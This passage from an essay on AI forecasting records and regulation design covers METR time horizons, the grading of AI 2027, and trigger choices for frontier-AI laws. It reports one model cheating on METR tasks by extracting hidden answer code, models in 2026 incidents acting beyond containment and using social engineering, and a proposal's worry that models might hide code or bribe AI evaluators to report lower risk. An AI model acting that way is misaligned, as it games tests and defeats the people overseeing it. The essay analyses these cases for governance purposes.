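Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the four ratios together, as in the example of the bull and the sceptic, gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If the four outcomes reflect a single trend, the ratio is more like 2 or 4 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line. People who publish forecasts of AI progress should probably have to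 show that they can predict more accurately than a trend line.

### Predicting the year ahead

Shorter forecasts produce a record sooner. For 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

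| Question for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
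| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and some were impressive, given that the best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened. The forecasts of real-world outcomes were worse. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as pollsters found. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance.

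In the survey, people who expected transformative AI by 2030 predicted scores slightly less accurately than the rest, but the difference was too small to show that either group was better at predicting them.

The survey now runs every year, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced the 2026 edition in January. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel, which was already answering questions in the summer of 2025 and had 339 experts at its public launch that November. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the institute's account of its spring survey, reports that over the previous nine months panelists had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. Nobody can score forecasts for 2040 yet.

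### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* cites its authors' "previous forecasting successes" as part of its basis. It also contains many checkable claims, and its authors have graded it twice.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario overestimated the best SWE-Bench Verified score for mid-2025 (85%, against an actual 74.5%) but slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. The overall figure depends on the method, since averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing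 power.

A forecast's score can depend on which version of the forecast the grader uses. In one case, coding ability progressed at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central path from the team's model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the curve the team published, which contained an error. The team reported both figures. For a track record, the published curve seems the fairer choice because it is the one readers saw.

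By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The rise from 65% is partly because they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Their largest numerical miss was again the public's concern about AI. They also conceded that China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted it would. An outside grading from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and the other 22 as emerging or not yet testable.

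Whether this is a good record depends on how other forecasts did. A scenario was wrong if events moved at 75% of the pace it predicted, but it may have been much less wrong than what most people expected in early 2025. A ratio like 256 to 1 compares two sets of numerical forecasts, so it can't be calculated for a sceptic who never wrote any down.

### METR's time horizon

The measure that forecasters now argue about most is METR's time horizon. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve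 to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, but models usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from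 people new to the task, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

Time horizons appeal to forecasters because the scale has no ceiling at 100% and the horizon has grown at a fairly steady rate. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

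The bigger problem is that METR ran short of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision, raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to just 31. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimated that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. With so few failures, small choices can change the estimates a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

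In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. A person who had bet that a model's time horizon would pass 24 hours by the summer would have lost under the first scoring method and won under the other two.

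METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. A METR researcher, answering a critic in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, admitted that the lack of long tasks was a real problem but said that differences between models are generally significant, because much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for every model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remained untested.

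### How extrapolations have fared

People who expected rapid progress overestimated it in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably strong arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was little more than a quarter of that. Progress still sped up, though without the jump that had seemed possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

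The next error was an underestimate. In January 2026 Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

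On November 20, METR published new measurements that cover longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that matches Cotra's 80th percentile, although Cotra's forecast was about an earlier set of tasks. A work week is still well short of the *AI 2027* pace, which the AI Futures Project had translated into a horizon of about three work weeks, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026.

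Extrapolating the trend gives different forecasts depending on the doubling time used. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a year of growth gives about 17 hours if the horizon doubles every 210 days, 33 hours if it doubles every 135 days, and 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. The forecasters who did best in 2026 relied on the most recent and steepest part of the curve, as *METR Time Horizons* did early in the year when it put growth at ten times a year. The same approach would have produced forecasts that were too high in 2025.

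The *AI 2027* team has meanwhile come to rely less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues want to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and they don't know what time horizon would correspond to that, or whether any finite one would. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and some to company revenue. The speed-up is closer to what they care about, but much of the evidence for it comes from asking employees, who may overestimate it. The change may well be sensible, but the speed-up is measured less precisely than time horizons are, so their future record will be harder for an outsider to check.

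### Does accuracy about scores earn trust about harm?

Track records mislead most easily when people remember only the hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions in public, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Listing only the 33 hits would make its predictions look much more accurate than they were. Audiences make the same mistake when they notice a forecaster only after a success. If 421 people guessed at random on ten even-odds questions, four or five of them would get at least nine right.

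Vague wording does similar damage. *AI 2027* said developers would update their models "frequently", and its authors graded this as correct. A reader replied that they had never defined the word and that he or she would have given them a B or B-minus. The authors also acknowledged that one passage they marked as true had already been true when they wrote it. Honest graders can limit the problem. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known set of predictions from 2024, does not count AI revenue as a success despite favourable headlines, because the prediction implied about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate was $60 billion.

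Even a complete and precise record of benchmark predictions is not enough to forecast a catastrophe. A forecaster also has to judge whether the skill carries over to real work, who will use it and how well defences will respond. Epoch AI observes that people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because some of them think benchmarks mean less. METR's November results give that view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

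The Forecasting Research Institute tested the inference directly by comparing 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices, and participants' scores differed little. Still, nobody can yet cite the tournament to show that accurate forecasters are more or less worried about AI risk than others.

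Forecasts of rare harms are also hard to score. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The second estimate is five times the first, but a year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely under either (99.7% against 98.5%). Ten years in a row without one would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.13 to 1.

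The same study contains the best reply to this objection. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By their own earlier answers, many of these experts should now put the yearly risk several times higher, even if they don't trust more worried forecasters. They could instead decide, perhaps rightly, that the test was easier than they had thought and means less. But since they gave the conditional estimate in advance, they would have to explain the change.

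Another reply is to forecast things closer to the harm. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomized trial in 2025 to see how much access to AI models helps people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the result. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology, whereas in the 2022 tournament the specialists were more accurate on AI benchmarks. So people who are good at predicting benchmark scores may not be good at predicting even the next step towards harm. After seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak, and the estimates moved much closer together. The uplift study thus produced the kind of agreement that Open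 Philanthropy had hoped for in 2023.

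## The case for restricting AI now instead of waiting for a test result

A conditional rule and a public forecasting record both depend on people seeing a test result and acting on it in time. Advocates of direct regulation think AI is already improving too fast for that, and want governments to start slowing it down without waiting for a result.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains why Anthropic, where he works, dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concluded that if-then commitments were dead and that people working on them should consider advocating rules that take effect immediately.

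### Slowing AI by any available means

Habryka would judge a regulation by how much it slows the growth of AI capabilities now, and by whether it leaves governments better able to slow that growth later. Candidate regulations include liability for harm, taxes or tariffs on the chips that train AI, moratoria on new data centres, extensive audits and partial nationalization. The aim is to slow progress step by step until it has effectively stopped. Habryka never thought a sudden pause was feasible in 2023.

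Liability makes developers pay for the damage their systems do, so they face an expected cost as soon as the law takes effect, and that cost rises as systems become able to do more damage. Chip taxes and data-centre moratoria reduce the computing power available for training, and audits take time and money.

Habryka also wants advocates to tell policymakers directly that AI could cause human extinction. In the example of the two legislators, advocates would try to change A's mind about the danger instead of designing a rule A can accept anyway. A would vote for the immediate rule once A's estimate of the danger rose from 10% to just over 25%. Habryka says almost every policymaker he had seen think seriously about the subject had concluded that preventing artificial superintelligence was paramount, but those policymakers may have been unusually receptive to begin with.

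*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against opening the conversation with extinction. It describes public unease as partly a protest against corporations and investors deciding everyone's future. It cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. People can hold that view without believing in extinction risk, so an advocate might win support for slower development without first making the harder case that the risk is real.

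Habryka also complained of wasted effort. His impression was that about 60% of the AI safety movement's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and conditional commitments, though nobody in the exchange had a proper count. Barnes replied that METR had hired few people away from full-time technical safety work. Habryka answered that entrepreneurs and communicators were scarcer than technical researchers. Karnofsky added that evaluations came before if-then commitments and have other uses.

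### Nobody may know what to do after a bad result

In response to a 2023 survey about funding for new benchmarks, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said there was a good chance that evaluations would fail to measure the real problems and so give a false sense of security. Even if evaluations did measure them, he thought, nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they found dangerous capabilities.

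Soares expected developers to train away the warning signs without fixing the cause, carry on regardless, or realize they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. In the last case, they might have to abandon the current way of building AI. He therefore wanted people to start work immediately on hard limits to capabilities and on alternative methods. Evaluations could help set such limits and check that developers obeyed them, but he did not expect that to be their main use.

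How far he was right depends on the danger. If a model could help a novice make a weapon, the plan is to stop users from getting that help. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models more resistant to such misuse. Habryka doubted that this would delay a serious attacker for long, but said he might be wrong.

The plan for more capable models is largely missing. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next set of thresholds, which the company's leaders thought had a reasonable chance of happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He was also very unsure how to make a superintelligent system safe, partly because some of the main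 risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced. If a test showed that such a system had arrived, the only proven safeguard a government could demand would be a halt.

### The timing argument

Before a safeguard can protect anyone from a new capability, testers have to notice the capability, officials have to agree that it is dangerous, a legislature has to pass a law, and developers have to build the safeguard. Companies keep releasing better models in the meantime, and if the next one comes out before these steps are finished, the safeguard may be out of date when it arrives.

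Agreement can be slow even inside one company. Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly enough that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty the "grey zone" and expects developers to be in it for a long time.

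Legislatures are slow too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the US House. Even after a law passes, its requirements can take a long time to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would take 18 months to begin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also criticizes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

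Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model released in January 2027. Testers take three months to notice it, and officials take nine months to agree that it is dangerous. The legislature then needs 24 months, the figure Transformer used in its warning about late laws, and developers need 12 months to build the safeguards. The safeguards are ready in January 2031. If companies release a better model every six months, they will have released eight more by then.

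A conditional rule shortens the process if the legislature passes it beforehand. Requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out the dangerous ability shortens the process further, because officials then don't have to agree that the danger is real.

| Step | No law yet | Law already passed | Law already passed, developer must rule the ability out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the ability | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
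| Agree that it is dangerous | 9 months | 9 months | 0 |
| Pass a law | 24 months | 0 | 0 |
| Build safeguards | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 48 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Better models released meanwhile | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Even the fastest version leaves a gap of 15 months. Karnofsky's buffer could cover it, but the buffer would have to be wide. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it grows about eighteenfold in 15 months. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do projects that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. The rule would then have to be triggered when models can finish tasks that take a person about nine hours. The best models can already finish tasks that take a work week, so under these assumptions a conditional rule with a wide enough buffer would be in force today. Supporters of conditional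 rules and Habryka would then disagree mainly about what the rule should require.

Supporters of conditional rules have a better answer to the timing argument: Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls for a delay when safeguards are not ready. If a law enforced this delay, no better model would come out during the 12 months it takes to build the safeguards, and the only gap left would be the time needed to notice the ability. The timing argument is therefore strongest against voluntary commitments. By 2026, Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own.

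Direct regulation, such as a chip tax, also has to pass the legislature. That could easily take as long as passing a conditional rule, so slow lawmaking is a reason to begin now with either. Unlike a conditional rule, direct measures need no agreement about a test result, and they can lengthen the time between models. If a tax lengthened that time from six months to twelve, only one better model would appear in the 15 months instead of two.

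### Have models already crossed the old lines?

People may also get used to each new ability and keep moving the point at which they would stop. As a remedy, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, proposes imagining what commitments people would have written a few years ago and then keeping them. It suggests that a commitment from 2020 might have called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had some degree of agency. Models have now done all of these things or come close. The post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

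The containment example is the strongest of the three. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, examined three incidents from the summer of 2026. In each, a model from OpenAI or Anthropic went outside the boundaries meant to contain it and acted on real systems without specific authorization.

One of the three incidents, which happened during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, fits less well because it was closer to exceeding instructions than to escaping. Scientific American reported that the agents had not broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off safety filters, and some of its instructions were faulty. Agents still acted outside the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs.

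Models have also crossed the deception threshold. IST notes that an agent in the British tests used social engineering (manipulating people), and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks. But the phrase "looks like" makes the threshold easy to meet, since a chatbot that confidently states a falsehood can look deceptive when it is only mistaken.

The agency example is unfair. Programs that played complex video games in 2019 already had some agency, so a commitment worded this way would have required an immediate pause. Probably few people in 2020 would have signed it.

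All three lines also come from someone who already knew what models could do, which makes it easy to pick lines that models have crossed and forget the ones they haven't. A fairer test would use thresholds that people published at the time. Habryka's view suggests that some of them would have been higher. He says that if he had been asked earlier for the ideal point at which to halt progress, he would probably have named roughly the capabilities he now expects in early 2027. People can also have good reasons to move a line, such as finding an ability less dangerous in use than they had feared.

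*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* answers that arguing over whether models really crossed the lines misses the point, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, before it definitely is. That may be the right standard of proof, but it is a different argument from the one about moved goalposts, and it would justify a pause after almost any ambiguous result. A footnote even counts a result that technically fell short of its line. The charge of moving goalposts would be much easier to settle if people wrote down their lines, with dates and reasons, before models reached them, which supporters of conditional regulation also want.

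### Whether an early pause would have helped

Karnofsky told Habryka that, with hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one around when the original Responsible Scaling Policy implied a pause. In his view, the 2023 pause would have prevented almost no additional catastrophic risk, while taking away many chances for researchers to do useful safety work and for the world to learn about AI. Researchers can only study behaviour that existing models show, and the models of 2023 showed less of the behaviour that worries people now.

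Habryka replied that he had not been campaigning for a sudden pause in 2023, though he thought humanity would have been better off with one. In his view, a short pause would have done little good by itself but would have made later pauses much more likely.

Neither Karnofsky nor Habryka thinks 2023 was the ideal moment to pause, but they disagree about whether governments need practice at pausing. Karnofsky compares the early pause with a later, better-timed one, but if the later pause was never going to happen, the alternative was no pause at all. Habryka's argument is also open to doubt, since governments might have tried a pause in 2023, seen no disaster, and become less willing to try again.

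### Political support and badly aimed measures

In early 2026, Karnofsky saw "roughly no" appetite for regulation meant to slow AI immediately. A commenter on his post objected that political will can change, and that Amodei could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

In September Amodei partly accepted this case and called for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Four days later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders about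 "plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

This is some evidence for Habryka's advice to state the danger plainly, although that summer's incidents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had already alarmed people. Opposition remained strong at the top of government, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. All three would also set up a system of evaluations, so they are not purely direct regulation.

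A measure can have support and still target the wrong problem. Habryka admits that many proposals for data-centre moratoriums rest partly on confused claims about environmental harm, though he thinks the general fear of AI behind them is reasonable. A moratorium written to protect water supplies might allow a data centre that recycles its water, even if the models trained there were dangerous. He also suspects that licensing would backfire, yet one of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

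Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes its owners count only a twentieth of the harm. Nobody could sue after human extinction. A chip tax reaches too widely, because it also falls on weather forecasters and hospitals. A legislature could exempt small buyers, but it would then have to decide how much computing power is enough to worry about.

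## The case for triggers other than test scores

A law that requires developers to test their models can't use the test results to decide who has to run the tests, so it needs some fact that officials can establish beforehand. Most legislatures that have written safety rules for advanced AI have chosen a compute threshold, a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some have added the developer's revenue or spending, and one recent proposal would use forecasts of disaster.

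These triggers also appeal to lawyers because a company can tell in advance whether a rule applies to it. Accountants can settle a dispute over revenue, whereas a dispute over a test score can depend on whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the test resembles the real danger.

### Counting operations

For a large language model, engineers usually estimate the number of training operations, *C*, with a simple formula:

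*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check the figure a developer reports against the developer's hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that rate, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Testers have no comparable way to check how fully they have elicited a model's capabilities.

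Compute thresholds use the amount of computation as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They found no research showing that models above that threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses rough proxies, but they think this one is getting worse.

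Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in the same month as the veto. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at these tasks, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they have more time to think about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include this extra computing because it happens after training.

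Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose they cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Within a year or so, a legislature that set its threshold at 10²⁶ because of that ability would miss most of the models that had it. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can also afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer remarkable.

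The compute count is also less clear than it looks. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, about 99% of the operations went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages of training at 10% to 20% of the total. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the later stages make up 1% of the total, the model stays under a threshold of 10²⁶. If they make up 20%, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold.

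A legislature can settle that point by counting all the stages, but it still has to decide whether to count a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy, whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger, regulated one. States may answer these questions differently, and a developer that knows the answers can plan its training to finish just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records closely, which removes much of the simplicity that made the threshold attractive.

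Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities or behaviour, and give two reasons against relying on one. First, experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so a legislature would struggle to define them. Second, they think much of the purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear, and a law triggered by those properties would take effect too late to do that.

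### Regulating the company instead of the model

Their alternative is to cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each product. In 2025 only five to ten American firms were developing models at the frontier, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending threshold could separate them from almost everyone else. OpenAI's status under such a rule would have been the same whether it released o1, o1-mini or something built in an entirely new way.

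The duties can also extend beyond finished models. A company might have to protect a secret training method or watch for an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and testing the model would not reveal either danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, so a legislature could use spending to decide which companies the law covers and still use capability thresholds to decide what those companies must do.

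A spending trigger misses a small company that finds a cheap route to a dangerous ability. Someone who downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards, for example, may spend very little. The trigger can also cover a large company that spends heavily on AI for cars or advertising but has no frontier model. Legislators can address the second problem by requiring both high spending and a large training run, as recent American bills do, but this makes the first problem worse because a developer then escapes by falling below either threshold.

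Revenue is a poorer guide than spending because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may train a very capable model before it sells anything. A rule that applies only to companies with high revenue would leave it out. Legislators who want to spare start-ups may accept this, but a lack of customers does not make a start-up's model safer.

### Forecasts made with inside information

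A regulator can use spending and computing power to decide which developers to watch, but these measures are little help in deciding when to stop a developer. For that decision, the Yale economist Jason Abaluck proposed in June 2026 that the government act on the predicted probability of a disaster (Abaluck 2026, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*). He objects that capability thresholds such as Karnofsky's are met only once an ability exists. By then, he argues, the dangerous change may already have happened, perhaps in an ability that nobody was measuring.

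A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasters, called evaluators, from different companies' models. Each evaluator could read but not change the code, training runs and research notes at every leading laboratory. It would estimate how likely particular disasters were within one, three, six and twelve months if a laboratory carried on as planned.

Every forecast has to be as precise as a betting-market contract. In Abaluck's example, the evaluators assume that OpenAI offers a future model, GPT-7, to the general public through its API before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

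If the probability rises above a set level, the government would pause development of frontier models and send in human auditors. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This rule gives the pause a clear condition for ending, which many such proposals lack. In ordinary times, laboratories would also need authorization for any training run or release with a forecast risk above a specified level.

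Whether AI can make such forecasts is an open question. Abaluck analysed results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which people and models predict events whose outcomes are still unknown. The best models of 2025 and 2026 were clearly better than those of 2024, and appeared to match the median member of the public but not proven superforecasters. The comparison with people is indirect. They answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, so Abaluck compared them with later models through models that were tested both then and later.

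The evaluators would have inside information that ForecastBench participants lack, and Abaluck wants to see whether it improves their forecasts before any government relies on them. They could first predict release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents, since these predictions can be checked often enough to score the evaluators. One suggested question is how much a new model can speed up the training of older ones. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person. Until the evaluators match the best human forecasters, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters.

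Even a good record on these questions would be little help in judging whether an estimated 2% chance of a million deaths should have been 0.2%, and the government would be stopping an industry based on that estimate.

### How developers and models might cheat the forecasters

A laboratory that wanted to avoid a pause could keep worrying results out of the records that evaluators read. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large civil penalties, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges under existing laws on false statements and obstruction. Regular audits would check that the records were complete. Employees could still discuss the most alarming findings in person, so the system would probably also need whistleblowers.

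A model under examination that writes much of a laboratory's code could also hide some of it, or offer an evaluator a favour in return for reporting a lower risk. Abaluck proposes using evaluators of different origins, not telling laboratories which ones are in use, and triggering an immediate response if anyone detects a model communicating with an evaluator. He concedes that regulators probably can't prevent every case of hidden code, and suggests that evaluators allow for this in their forecasts.

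Using a variety of evaluators protects against corrupted evaluators better than against missing records. If the regulator took the median of five evaluators, a model would have to corrupt three of them to control the result. But all five would read the same records, so a missing file would mislead all of them.

The evaluators are also a security risk, because a copy of Claude that can read all of OpenAI's code might help Anthropic reproduce it. Abaluck would therefore run them in sealed systems with no outgoing network connection. The only output would be the probabilities and a confidential explanation for regulators, so outsiders would find it hard to check why a probability had changed.

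A developer might also exploit the wording of a forecast. In the GPT-7 example, the forecast applies only if OpenAI releases the model without enhanced safeguards. If OpenAI added weak safeguards and called them enhanced, it could argue that the forecast no longer applied. The agency would need a separate forecast for each realistic set of safeguards, and someone would have to judge which set the company had actually built.

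Abaluck considers a chance of human extinction above 10% within a year plainly intolerable, but leaves the right threshold to further study, since even a modest risk might justify a halt. He suggests that the headline figure could be the largest of the separate risks, but this can understate the total risk. If three independent disasters each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. A regulator with a 5% limit would act if it used the total, but not if it used the largest single risk.

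The proposal also still needs simpler triggers. A laboratory would have to open its records only if it passed a compute or capability threshold, and someone would have to choose that threshold.

### Who comes under the laws

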